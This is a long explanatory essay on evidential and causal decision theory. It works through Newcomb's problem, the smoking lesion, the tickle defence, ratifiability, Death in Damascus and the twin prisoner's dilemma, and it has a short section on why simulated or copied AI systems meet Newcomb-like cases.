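# When an AI system should treat its own actions as evidence about the world

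## What does it mean for an action to be evidence?

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, should choose when it does not know everything that bears on the outcome. The theory describes a choice by the acts open to the agent, the states the world might be in, and the utility of each act in each state, a number for how good the result would be. An act matters mostly because of what it causes. But it can also be evidence, from which the agent or an observer can learn something about the world that the act did not cause. Philosophers have disagreed for more than half a century about what a rational agent should do with such evidence.

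People in a doctor's waiting room are on average sicker than people in the street, so learning that a neighbour has booked an appointment is some reason to think they are ill. But booking the appointment did not cause the illness, and cancelling it would not cure it. A person who judged acts purely by what they indicate would still avoid the doctor to keep the probability of illness down. *Causation and Decision Theory* (Pearl, 2021) lists this among the absurd results of such reasoning, along with tampering with barometers to prevent storms. It is harder to say exactly what the mistake is and whether it is always a mistake.

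### Why an act and a state go together

Sometimes an act is evidence of a state because it causes that state. In the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a student is 90% confident of passing an exam if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. The chapter gives passing a utility of 5 if she has fun instead of studying and 1 if she studies, and failing a utility of −2 and −8 respectively. Studying therefore has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has an expected utility of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study. The argument that she should skip studying because she would rather have had fun whether she passes or fails is mistaken, because it ignores how studying changes her chance of passing. Nobody disputes that she should take this kind of causal connection into account.

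An act and a state can also share a cause. In the 1950s, as the link between smoking and lung cancer became widely known, tobacco companies promoted the idea that a gene causes both the desire to smoke and the cancer. Stern, in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, calls a world where this is true "Big Tobacco's Dream". In that world, smoking is evidence of lung cancer but doesn't cause it. Similarly, if two people think alike because the same things shaped both their minds, each can learn from her own decision what the other has probably decided. The state may also cause the act, as when an illness leads someone to see a doctor.

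Finally, someone may have predicted the action and arranged the world accordingly. If a shopkeeper foresees that a customer will come in on Friday and orders stock on Wednesday, the customer's arrival is evidence that the shelf is full, though the arrival did not fill it. This is also a case of shared cause, since something about the customer's habits led to both the forecast and the visit. It deserves separate treatment because a good predictor may pick up on anything that goes into the decision, including the agent's way of reasoning about it, while a gene works through one channel, perhaps a craving that the smoker can notice.

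Stern adds an unusual case, in which two independent causes have a common effect that the agent already knows about. Muggsy knows that he is short. On his planet, one gene causes shortness and a liking for cigarettes, and another causes shortness and lung cancer. Not smoking is evidence that Muggsy lacks the first gene and, given that he is short, evidence that he has the second. It therefore gives him some reason to fear cancer, but smoking would do nothing to prevent it.

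### Observing an act and setting it

Probability theory has a standard measure of what one fact indicates about another. The conditional probability of a state given an act is

P(state | act) = P(state and act) / P(act),

that is, the share of the cases with the act in which the state also holds. The tobacco companies' story has a causal graph with three nodes:

smoking ← gene → cancer

Each arrow runs from a cause to its effect, and no arrow joins smoking to cancer. In a made-up population of 1,000 people, 200 carry the gene. Of the carriers, 160 smoke, as do 160 of the 800 non-carriers. Half of the carriers and 5% of the non-carriers get cancer, whether they smoke or not. The 320 smokers therefore have 80 + 8 = 88 cases of cancer, so P(cancer | smoke) is 27.5%. The 680 non-smokers have 20 + 32 = 52 cases, or about 7.6%, so smoking is strong evidence of cancer here.

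Now suppose a government forces all 1,000 to smoke. The same people still carry the gene, and 100 carriers and 40 others fall ill, which is 14%. If the government bans smoking instead, the figure is again 14%. This is the probability after an intervention, in which something outside the system sets a variable, so the variable's value carries no information about its usual causes. In *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, Pearl (2013) writes the probability under forced smoking as P(cancer | do(smoke)). He compares someone who reads a low figure off a barometer with someone who forces the needle to that figure. Ordinary conditioning treats the two cases alike, though only the first reading is evidence about the weather.

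The recipe for computing the second kind of probability is short. In the graph above, the probability of any full description of a person is a product with one factor per node:

P(gene) × P(smoking | gene) × P(cancer | gene).

An intervention on smoking deletes the middle factor, sets smoking to the chosen value and leaves the other two factors unchanged. On the diagram, this removes the arrow that points into smoking. The two probabilities are equal whenever the causes of the act are connected with the outcome only through the act, so the exam student can ignore the distinction if nothing else links her studying to her result.

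### Two rules for choosing

Each kind of probability gives a rule of choice. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the highest expected utility conditional on one's performing it. For each act the agent takes the utility of that act in every possible state, weights it by the probability of the state given the act, and adds up:

V(act) = Σ P(state | act) × u(act, state).

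Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence. The sum has the same shape and different weights:

U(act) = Σ P(state | do(act)) × u(act, state).

If the act has no influence on the state, the weight is P(state) for every act. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) explains the difference between EDT and CDT in statistical terms. EDT compares the average utility of those who in fact act one way or the other, while CDT compares the averages that would result if everyone had to act one way or the other. The causal rule can also be written without do-notation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes two other versions. Robert Stalnaker proposed using the probability that the state *would* obtain if the agent were to act, and David Lewis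 divided up the possibilities by how the things the agent cares about depend on her acts, then averaged over those. The versions agree on the standard cases.

The formulas rest on two ways of supposing that something is so. The textbook chapter illustrates them with the Nazi nuclear programme. If Germany *did* have nuclear weapons in 1944, something must have stopped Hitler from using them, since we know he did not. If Germany *had had* them, he would probably have used them. EDT evaluates acts in the first way and CDT in the second. Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* describes the first as supposing that one learns of the act and the second as supposing that one brings it about. Learning that I own a Rolex gives me good evidence that I am rich, but buying one makes me poorer by its price.

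The two rules can disagree in the smoking example. If smoking is worth 1 and cancer −10, then under EDT smoking scores 1 − 2.75 = −1.75 and abstaining scores about −0.76, so the agent abstains. Under CDT, smoking scores 1 − 1.4 = −0.4 and abstaining scores −1.4, so the agent smokes. Many defenders of EDT deny that their theory leads to abstaining. They argue that a smoker who already feels the craving learns nothing more from giving in to it.

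The causal rule also raises a puzzle, because nobody else moves the smoker's hand. Her choice has causes, and the gene may be one of them. Stern follows a line of work that handles this by treating the agent's options as interventions, each a new cause of the act with no causes of its own inside the graph. The agent can then use conditional probabilities, as an evidentialist would, and still reach the causal verdict. Much of the dispute depends on whether an agent is entitled to think of her own choice this way.

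### Newcomb's problem

The smoking case is a poor test of the two rules because intuitions about health and habit interfere. The physicist William Newcomb invented a cleaner test in 1960, and Nozick (1969) first discussed it in print, in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000, and the other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. Beforehand, a reliable predictor examined her. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected her to take only that box, and left the box empty if it expected her to take both. She knows all this except what it predicted, and nothing she does now can change the contents.

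| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let the predictor be right 99% of the time, and let utility be proportional to money. Under EDT, the agent who supposes that she takes one box is 99% sure that the million is there:

V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.

If she supposes that she takes both, she is 99% sure that it is not:

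V(both boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

Under EDT, taking one box is worth ninety times as much as taking both. CDT uses the probability p that she assigns, before choosing, to the million being in the box. Her choice does not affect whether it is there, so p is the same in both calculations. One box is worth $1,000,000 × p and both are worth $1,000,000 × p + $1,000, so taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever p is. The student's argument about fun had the same form but failed because, unlike here, her act affected the state.

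The conflict does not need an uncanny predictor. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, works it out for any accuracy R. EDT prefers one box when

R × $1,000,000 > $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000,

which simplifies to R > 0.5005. A predictor barely better than a coin is enough, because the million is so much larger than the thousand. With a large prize only ten times the small one the threshold is still just 55%. Nozick presumed that at 60% accuracy everyone would take both boxes, and Neal, who also favours two boxes, doubts it. At 60% the evidential sums are $600,000 against $401,000, and an evidentialist has no reason to treat that differently from the 99% case.

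For an act to be evidence of what was predicted, the predictor must be right with high probability *given each act*, not just right about most people. Stalnaker, in a recollection that Fusco quotes, at first saw no mystery in the predictor's success, because nearly everyone will take both boxes. It can predict two boxes every time and be right for about 90% of people. But this predictor is wrong about every one-boxer. It always leaves the opaque box empty, so the choice is no evidence of what the box contains, and EDT itself says to take both.

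Neal adds that the act must remain evidence given everything else the agent knows. He discusses a published story in which the oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. She is, and she knows that nearly all her fellow students take both boxes. She can therefore infer that the opaque box is empty before she decides, and her decision gives her no further evidence about it. However good the oracle's record, this is no longer Newcomb's problem, or even a *Newcomb-like problem*, which is any choice in which the act is evidence about something relevant that it does not cause.

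*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment in which people faced a problem like Newcomb's, with an AI system supposedly predicting each participant's choice. The system neither revealed its prediction nor recommended a choice, and participants heard nothing about its accuracy. Even so, some gave up a guaranteed reward, as one-boxers do. Those who took one box and those who took two held similar beliefs about the system's accuracy, so they probably disagreed about how those beliefs should affect their choice.

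### Three questions that run together

EDT and CDT agree on what an agent should believe once she has acted. The usual norm, conditionalization, is that an agent who learns a fact should adopt her old probabilities conditional on that fact, and her own behaviour is a fact like any other. Suppose a convinced causal decision theorist has just taken both boxes from the 99% predictor and has not yet opened the opaque one. She should expect it to be empty. With a 1% chance of holding $1 million, it is worth $10,000 to her, so if a stranger offers $20,000 for it unopened, she should sell. If she had taken only the opaque box, she should refuse any offer under $990,000. The smoker in Big Tobacco's Dream should likewise treat her habit as a reason to get her lungs checked.

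EDT and CDT disagree about whether the same news should count *before* the act, as a reason for choosing it. The causal decision theorist who sells her box cheaply thinks she has learned something unwelcome about a situation that was already in place, not that she chose badly. An evidentialist replies that she could foresee this news and chose the act anyway. Much confusion comes from conflating the question of whether to learn from an act with the question of whether to choose it, as when someone argues that because it would be irrational to ignore what an act reveals, it must be irrational to choose an act that reveals something bad.

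Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should assign probabilities to her own acts while she is still deciding. EDT seems to require this, because P(state | act) is defined by dividing by P(act), so it is undefined when P(act) is zero. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Isaac Levi holds that deliberation crowds out prediction. On his view, a person weighing up what to do has no degree of belief about what she will do, and theories that assign her one misdescribe her. James Joyce, a leading causal decision theorist, answers that CDT can do without such probabilities but that an agent may still have them. He grants that they are awkward to measure, because the usual test of a degree of belief is the odds at which a person would bet, and someone who bets on her own conduct gains a reason to act so that she wins. Joyce also holds that an agent who regards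 herself as free need not base her beliefs about what she will do on her past record, because her decision is new evidence about what she will do.

In Newcomb's problem this last dispute doesn't affect what CDT recommends, since taking two boxes leads by $1,000 at any value of p. It does matter in a slightly different example from the *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* chapter, where the agent picks one of three boxes and the transparent one always holds £100. If the predictor expected her to choose red, the red box holds £120 and the green £130. If it expected green, red holds £90 and green £70. If it expected transparent, each holds £100. For an agent who finds the three predictions equally likely, red has the highest causal expected value, at about £103. But as she leans towards red, she should grow confident that the predictor expected red, which makes green the better choice at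 £130. As she leans towards green, green becomes the worst of the three. Her forecast of her own act changes which box CDT recommends, so a causal decision theorist cannot always set self-prediction aside.

### Why AI systems meet such cases more often

Neal thinks real people could face Newcomb's problem, because a predictor with enough data on which kinds of people take one box could beat the 50.05% threshold by statistics alone. Neal is disagreeing with the philosopher Arif Ahmed, whom he quotes as writing that the problem "never has faced and never will face any real person". But Neal thinks near-perfect prediction of a human would require simulating the person's thoughts, which is beyond present technology.

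Running a software agent in advance to see what it will do is ordinary practice. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, note that one can run multiple copies of an AI system, erase its memory, inspect its source code and watch what it does in simulated environments. Each of these recreates part of Newcomb's set-up. When many copies of one model face the same choice, what one does is evidence about what the others do. A developer who tests a model and uses the results to decide how much access to give it acts like Newcomb's predictor, who decides what to put in the box by predicting the agent's choice. Other AI systems may also be in the predictor's position. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that artificial agents might condition their moves on each other's source code, which people cannot do.

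The predictions need not be perfect. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) allows for an AI that can use randomness the simulator cannot reproduce, so a test run shows only how likely each act is. A good simulation also raises a difficulty that rarely arises in human cases. If a system cannot tell the test from the real situation, it cannot be sure that its act is *only* evidence about the prediction, because if it is the copy in the test, its act causes the prediction.

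## Does the evidence survive once the agent knows its own reasons?

A smoker in the tobacco companies' world cannot change her risk of cancer, yet EDT seems to require her to abstain in order to avoid the bad news. *Egan and Agents* quotes David Lewis's complaint that this is an ostrich's policy of "managing the news". Evidentialists who think she should smoke reply that she already has the bad news from her craving.

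### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

Philosophers call the standard version of the case the smoking lesion. Suppose that 20% of people have a lesion that causes cancer and also causes an urge to smoke. The urge comes to 90% of people with the lesion and 10% of people without it. Of those who feel the urge, 80% smoke, and so do 10% of those who don't. Smoking itself is harmless. A population of 1,000 then divides like this:

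| | Lesion | No lesion | Chance of lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urge, smokes | 144 | 64 | 69% |
| Urge, abstains | 36 | 16 | 69% |
| No urge, smokes | 2 | 72 | 3% |
| No urge, abstains | 18 | 648 | 3% |

Of the 282 smokers, 146 (52%) have the lesion, compared with 54 (7.5%) of the 718 abstainers. If an agent knew only these totals, her own smoking would tell her a lot about whether she has the lesion. But she also knows whether she feels the urge to smoke, and if she does, her chance of having the lesion is 69% whether she smokes or not. The urge screens off the act from the lesion, meaning that once she knows about the urge, the act gives her no further information about the lesion.

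This changes what EDT recommends. As before, smoking is worth 1 and cancer −10. Suppose that half of people with the lesion get cancer, as do 5% of those without it. For someone who ignores her urge, smoking has an expected value of about −1.8 and abstaining about −0.8, so she abstains. For someone who takes the urge into account, the chance of cancer is 36% whether or not she smokes. Smoking then has an expected value of −2.6 and abstaining −3.6, so she smokes. Smoking is better by 1, the same margin as under CDT.

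The argument got its name, the tickle defence, from the idea of a noticeable sensation that carries all the relevant news. Newcomb's predictor leaves no such sensation behind. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that a rational agent always has a substitute, a "metatickle", which is a proposition describing her own beliefs and desires. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, sets out the assumption behind this. Eells supposed that a hidden cause can make a rational person act only by giving her beliefs and desires in whose light the act is best, and that she believes this about herself. If T is the metatickle, then

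P(state | act and T) = P(state | T),

and an agent who knows T can ignore what her act indicates. She takes both of Newcomb's boxes, because whatever made her predictable is already in T.

### Where the defence fails

The defence works only if the hidden cause acts solely through something the agent knows. The blog post *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a commentary on a book by the evidentialist Arif Ahmed, separates two assumptions, either of which can be false: that the gene causes smoking by causing a desire, and that the smoker knows her desires.

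Bas van Fraassen suggested a case in which the lesion also affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. In the population above, suppose that among people with the urge, 90% of those with the lesion smoke and only 60% of the others do. Then 162 of the 210 smokers with the urge have the lesion (77%), against 18 of the 50 abstainers with the urge (36%). Smoking is therefore still evidence of the lesion after the agent notices her urge, and EDT again favours abstaining, with an expected utility of about −2.1 against −3.0 for smoking. Ahmed replies that such a person does not really choose whether to smoke. She chooses whether to try, and trying is no evidence of the lesion. That may be right for this case, but the problem would return if the lesion also affected whether she tries. Stern's *The Chances of Choices* gives the matching version of Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor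 uses both the agent's inclination and whether she follows through on it.

The assumption of self-knowledge is harder to defend. According to *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, decision theory requires only that an agent choose the act that is best by her actual beliefs and desires, and she could do this reliably without knowing what they are. The post describes a smoker who believes that the gene produces a desire so overwhelming that everyone who has it would rather smoke and have cancer than abstain and not have it. She has only a mild taste for cigarettes but doesn't know how strong her desire is. Abstaining is therefore excellent evidence that she lacks the gene, so under EDT she abstains.

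Lewis granted that the defence works for a fully rational agent, if rationality includes self-knowledge, but thought that decision theory should also serve the partly rational. Huttegger answers that the same complaint applies to CDT, since few people can list and weigh every relevant causal hypothesis, and that the aim is to compare the best versions of the two theories. That is a fair defence of the comparison, but it is less helpful to anyone who wants to know what a particular agent should do. A language model's choices come from billions of learned numerical weights, which it normally cannot inspect. If its developers have watched thousands of its copies choose, they may well predict its choice better than it can by reviewing its reasons. In that case, its reasons do not screen off its act from their prediction.

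Ahmed suggests that deliberation could supply the missing knowledge, because as the smoker decides to smoke, she becomes confident that she will, and this reveals her desire. The post objects that this knowledge comes too late. While she is only fairly confident that she will smoke, smoking is still bad news. Once she is certain, she learns nothing from smoking, but by then she has made up her mind, and the evidential value of abstaining is undefined because abstaining has probability zero.

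### Ratifiable acts and Death in Damascus

Richard Jeffrey, whose book *The Logic of Decision* is the classic statement of EDT, tried to make the rule account for the agent's knowledge of her decision. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan, 2023) explains that Jeffrey wanted the agent to judge her options by the news value she expects them to have after she has decided, not by their news value now. An act passes this test, and is called ratifiable, if it still looks best by its effects once the agent is sure she will perform it.

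In Newcomb's problem, this favours taking both boxes. If the agent is sure that she will take only the opaque box, she should be confident that it holds the million. Taking the other box as well would then bring her another $1,000, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. If she is sure that she will take both, she should expect the opaque box to be empty, and leaving the $1,000 behind would gain her nothing. Two-boxing is therefore ratifiable, although an agent who is sure she will do it expects to end up with very little.

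Some problems have no ratifiable act at all. In an old story, a man meets Death in the market at Damascus and learns that Death is coming for him the next day. He flees to Aleppo, where he finds Death waiting, because that was where the appointment had been all along. Khan gives the traveller, here called Tereza, a utility of 10 for surviving and a cost of 1 for the journey:

| Tereza's choice | If Death waits in Damascus | If Death waits in Aleppo |
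|---|---|---|
| Staying | 0 | 10 |
| Fleeing | 9 | −1 |

Death has already chosen where to look for her and is right 99% of the time. Under EDT, staying is worth 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 and fleeing is worth 0.01 × 9 − 0.99 × 1 = −0.9. EDT therefore recommends staying, since she will probably die either way and fleeing also costs her the fare.

For a causal decision theorist, the better choice depends on q, the probability that Death will be in Aleppo. Staying is worth 10q and fleeing is worth 9 − 10q, so she should flee if q is below 0.45 and stay if it is above. But being sure of either choice gives her a reason to make the other. If she is sure that she will stay, q is 0.01 and fleeing looks far better, at 8.9 against 0.1. If she is sure that she will flee, q is 0.99 and staying looks better, at 9.9 against −0.9.

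Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who introduced the case into decision theory, thought this indecision was the correct result, since neither act is ratifiable. James Joyce and Frank Arntzenius let the agent continue the process until it settles. Her probability of fleeing ends up a little under one half, where q is 0.45 and both acts are worth 4.5. If she has a device that can flee or stay for her with those odds, using it is the only choice she would not regret on learning she had made it.

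Ratifiability does not settle every unstable case. Andy Egan imagined Paul, who can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Paul would like a world without psychopaths, but he would much rather live in a world with them than die, and he is confident that only a psychopath would press. He currently thinks he is unlikely to be a psychopath, so CDT favours pressing. EDT favours not pressing, because pressing would be evidence that he is one. *Egan and Agents* reports that trained philosophers with no background in decision theory strongly agree with EDT here. Yet if Paul were sure that he would not press, he would think himself normal, and pressing would look attractive again. Neither act is ratifiable, so ratifiability cannot explain why people are so sure that he should not press.

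### Following deliberation step by step

Eells and Jeffrey both assumed that by the end of deliberation an agent knows enough about herself that her act gives her no further evidence. Neither said much about how she reaches that point. Brian Skyrms modeled deliberation as a process in time. The agent assigns a probability to each of her possible acts, and an act's probability rises as long as it has the higher expected utility.

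For Newcomb's problem the model depends on one quantity, the gap

P(million | one box) − P(million | both boxes).

In Newcomb's problem, the expected value of taking one box is $1,000,000 times the probability that the opaque box is full if the agent takes only that box. The expected value of taking both is $1,000,000 times the probability that it is full if she takes both, plus $1,000. Evidential decision theory (EDT) therefore favours one box whenever the first probability exceeds the second by more than 0.001. If thinking changes only how likely she is to choose each act, the difference stays at 0.98 for a 99% accurate predictor, and she ends up taking one box.

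Skyrms represented Eells's idea by letting the gap shrink to zero as the agent becomes certain of either act. An agent who starts undecided has a large gap and moves towards taking one box. As she nears certainty, the gap falls below 0.001, taking both boxes looks better, and she moves back. She settles where the gap is exactly 0.001. If x is her probability of taking both boxes and the gap is, for example, 3.2x(1 − x), she settles at about x = 0.0003. She is almost sure that she will take one box but, in Skyrms's words, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". She becomes certain of taking both boxes only if she was nearly certain of it to begin with. Eells replied that people feel some urgency to decide and so avoid getting stuck. Huttegger objects that EDT includes no such urgency, so this reply amounts to a new theory.

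In Huttegger's own model, the two conditional probabilities move towards each other throughout deliberation, regardless of what the agent currently expects to do or how certain she is, and once they meet they stay together. She may lean towards one box at first, but when the gap between them falls below 0.001 she starts to favour taking both, and she ends up certain of it. She doesn't stop deliberating where the two acts tie, because as long as act and prediction are correlated, more thinking might still turn up something relevant. The correlation doesn't have to disappear entirely, since a gap of 0.0005 is already small enough. The result covers a large class of models, because the exact speeds at which the probabilities move don't matter as long as the gap closes far enough.

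This conclusion depends on the assumption that self-examination shows the agent what determines her choice. Huttegger grants that it does not always do so. Deliberation can cycle without settling, and an agent may reasonably believe that the predictor knows more about how she decides than she does. Huttegger says that an agent "acts with integrity" if her choice depends only on her beliefs, her utilities and the decision rule that she thinks correct. Evidential and causal reasoning agree about Newcomb's problem for an agent who acts with integrity and knows it. If she suspects that hidden factors also influence her, evidential reasoning may still lead her to take one box. Under CDT she would take both boxes, but she still would not believe that her reasons alone determined the choice.

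Khan applied the same model to Death in Damascus and found that the agreement breaks down even for an agent whose self-examination succeeds completely. The reason is a small piece of algebra. Write s for the probability that Death is in Aleppo if Tereza stays, and f for the same probability if she flees. Under EDT staying is worth 10s and fleeing is worth 9 − 10f, so she is indifferent when

s + f = 0.9.

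In Newcomb's problem, indifference depends on the difference between two conditional probabilities. Deliberation shrinks that difference, so every agent eventually passes the point of indifference. In Damascus, indifference depends on the sum of the two probabilities, s and f. Khan thinks they most plausibly approach each other at the same rate. If they do, their sum never changes, and Tereza's starting probabilities determine which choice she settles on. With a 99% predictor, s is 0.01 and f is 0.99, so the sum is 1 and she becomes certain that she will stay. If she thought Death was worse at predicting flight, with f at 0.8, the sum would be 0.81 and she would become certain that she will flee.

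In the original case, a deliberating causalist ends up indifferent, with a probability of fleeing a little under one half. For the evidentialist to end up there too, s and f would have to change at different rates, chosen to bring her to exactly that point. Alternatively, she could start with the right probability of fleeing and with s and f already adding up to 0.9, but then deliberation would have changed nothing. Khan reasonably calls such a reconciliation forced. More generally, if survival is worth v more than death and flight costs c, Tereza is indifferent when s + f = 1 − c/v, so a more expensive journey leaves fewer starting points from which she flees.

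The mismatch also arises because only the causalist goes on treating her act as evidence for her beliefs. Once the evidentialist is self-aware enough to screen off her act, she learns nothing about where Death is from leaning towards Aleppo. The causalist in Joyce's model still learns from her own leanings, which keeps her balanced.

### Can a deliberating agent predict itself?

In all these models, the agent has probabilities for her own acts while she is still deciding. Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn deny that she can rationally have any. Spohn thought it "absurd" to assume subjective probabilities for things a person can bring about as she pleases. If they are right, Skyrms's process cannot start.

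Their best-known argument is about betting odds, the usual measure of a degree of belief. Suppose a diner prefers red wine to white by an amount she values at $2, and someone offers her a bet that she will order white. If a ticket costs $1 and returns $4, she can order white and gain $3, which more than makes up for the wine. If the ticket costs $100 and returns $103, she gains the same $3. For an ordinary event, the first ticket would be a good buy at any probability above 25%, and the second only above about 97%. But because she decides what to order, she would take either bet, order white and win. If the gain were below $2, she would refuse at any odds and drink red. Her betting therefore doesn't show how probable she thinks her act is, and Spohn concluded that she assigns it no probability.

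Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, credits Wlodek Rabinowicz with working out why only the gain matters, although Rabinowicz does not think that deliberation rules out self-prediction. Hájek also accepts that part of the argument, but rejects the assumption that a probability just is a betting rate, because a bet can affect the event it is about. Hájek is highly confident of falling asleep tonight, but would be far less so with a million dollars riding on it. Nothing in the argument is specific to deliberation either, so it would equally rule out probabilities for what the diner will order next week, which Levi and Spohn do not want to forbid. Hájek also builds on Joyce's point that an agent's own decision gives her new evidence. Hájek argues that if she has better evidence than the onlookers, it would be strange for that to make her the only person who can't assign a probability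 to her choice.

Levi also argued that decision rules would be pointless if a rational agent assigned probabilities to her options. She would have to be certain that she will choose rationally, so she would regard only the rational options as possible, and she would have no use for a rule that tells rational options from irrational ones. Hájek answers that a rational person can doubt that she will be rational when she chooses. Even if she is certain of it, she may not yet know *which* option is rational, and she deliberates to find out. She can also be certain that she will not do something, such as drink petrol, and still be able to do it.

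The ban would also extend to other beliefs. If a traveller believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, then he could not assign a probability to her worrying while he is choosing between Iraq and Italy. If he believes that his twin will choose as he does, he could not assign a probability to the twin's choice either. A person who thought yesterday that she would probably order red would have to give up that opinion when she picked up the menu and form one again when she ordered, though she would not have learned anything in the usual way at either point.

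Spohn also argued, without appealing to bets, that an agent chooses the act she likes best however probable it is, so the probabilities of her own acts have no role in a theory of choice. This is correct for a causalist facing Newcomb's problem, but wrong about Death in Damascus, where her opinion of where she will go affects her opinion of where Death is, and so the causal value of each act. Hájek points out that game theory also uses such probabilities. Huw Price has more recently suggested a compromise, in which a deliberating agent may have these probabilities but they are muted, so that they do not guide her decision. This gives up the claim that she cannot have them, and in an unstable problem it would stop her from using information she needs. The case against self-prediction is therefore weak, and formal models of agents that predict their own actions do not have to answer it first.

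### When is a choice genuine?

A more promising thought behind Levi's and Spohn's view is that a free choice should not be evidence about the past for the person making it. Frank Ramsey wrote in 1929 that a present volition is irrelevant, for us, to any past event, although others, or we ourselves later, may take it as a sign of the past. Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour made this precise by treating genuine decisions as interventions. A smoker can then follow EDT and still smoke, because she conditions on her *decision to smoke*, which the lesion does not cause, instead of on her smoking.

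On this view, evidentialists and causalists can share one rule and disagree only about what a choice is. But in Newcomb's problem, the agent has excellent reason to think she is not intervening, because the predictor foresees nearly everyone. Stern's interventionist answer is that the agent should suspect she has no genuine choice but choose as if she had one, because the standards of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. An evidentialist will ask why she should plan for a situation she thinks is unlikely.

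Stern also finds a technical gap in the argument. Two events can be evidence of each other for an agent even if they are unconnected in every causal account she takes seriously. Suppose that she trusts two weather forecasters equally. The first gives an 80% chance of rain in New Orleans and an 80% chance of bad air in Shanghai, and the second gives 40% for each. Both treat the two events as independent. Her probability for bad air is initially 60%. If she sees rain in New Orleans, the first forecaster becomes twice as credible as the second, and her probability for bad air rises to 67%. Her own decisions could work the same way. If one theory of her makes both smoking and cancer likely and another makes both unlikely, then deciding to smoke supports the theory that makes cancer likely, even if both theories treat the decision as an intervention.

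The gap closes if every theory she takes seriously gives her decision the same chance. The decision is then no evidence for one theory over another, and it cannot change her opinion of anything it does not affect. Stern considers two conditions on genuine choice that would guarantee this. Under "Chance Transparency", the agent is certain of her chance of choosing each option, whatever that chance is. Under "Chance Indifference", all her options are equally likely until she decides, because a choice influenced by the chances would not be fully hers.

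The stronger condition, Chance Indifference, also covers cases in which an agent already knows something about the result of her choice. Suppose an oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Smoking can cause low birth weight, and so can a much more dangerous genetic disorder. Given this news, deciding to smoke is evidence that smoking, and not the disorder, explains the low weight, so an evidentialist would have a reason to smoke. Treating the decision as an intervention does not help, because the news concerns one of its effects. Chance Transparency does not help either, because the correlation remains even if she knows exactly how likely she is to smoke. Under Chance Indifference, she no longer has a genuine choice, because the oracle's news has made smoking more likely than not.

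Chance Indifference sets a demanding standard for choice. Upbringing and character incline people one way in most decisions, and few would say that they therefore choose nothing. A program that picks one option 90% of the time would make no genuine choice under Chance Indifference, though it could satisfy Chance Transparency if it knew the figure. Stern does not claim that Chance Indifference is true, and allows that it may be naive. Stern adds that if it is false, interventionists have a new reason to doubt the causal verdicts they set out to defend.

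## Should a choice count as evidence about a predictor or a copy?

An agent's choice is hardest to dismiss as evidence when the evidence is about a copy of the agent or a good predictor. A smoker who has noticed her craving may learn nothing more from her choice. But a copy has the same cravings as the agent, weighs the same reasons and has the same second thoughts. The agent's choice would give her no further evidence about the copy's only if she knew her reasons well enough to work out her decision before making it.

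### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would rather cooperate together than defect together. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, describe a version in which the other player is a psychological twin who reasons in the same way:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
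|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the prediction, and David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems are the same. The players sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Under CDT, both defect, because defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does, and each leaves with $1,000. Under EDT, both cooperate and each leaves with $1,000,000. As in Newcomb's problem, this is still EDT's recommendation if the players' choices match only slightly more often than chance.

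The case is hardest for CDT when the twin is exact. Suppose the player is a deterministic computer program and its twin is a second run of that program on the same input. Unless the hardware fails, both runs must give the same output, so they get either $1,000,000 each or $1,000 each. Now suppose the player is 99% confident that its twin will defect. Under CDT, cooperating is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 and defecting is worth $11,000. But the player knows that it will get $1,000,000 if it cooperates, so it should never expect $10,000 from cooperating.

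A causalist can answer that the $10,000 measures what cooperating would contribute, given what the copy is probably doing, and isn't a forecast. This is consistent, but the program then has to vary its own output while holding its copy's output fixed, so it has to suppose that the same code gives two answers to the same input. Many philosophers think that a deterministic agent can still make real choices, although only one of its options is compatible with the past. If they are right, it is not much stranger for the agent to choose between two possibilities for its copy.

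### Dominance and the wealth of one-boxers

The best-known argument for one-boxing is the taunt "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Causalists accept that one-boxers end up far richer on average, but object to the comparison. As Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) put the causalist's case in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, two-boxers do better both among people who walk into a room with an empty opaque box and among those who walk into a room with a full one. One-boxers are richer overall because they tend to walk into better rooms. The philosopher Schwarz accordingly holds that taking both boxes is rational, even though nearly all the people who irrationally take one leave as millionaires.

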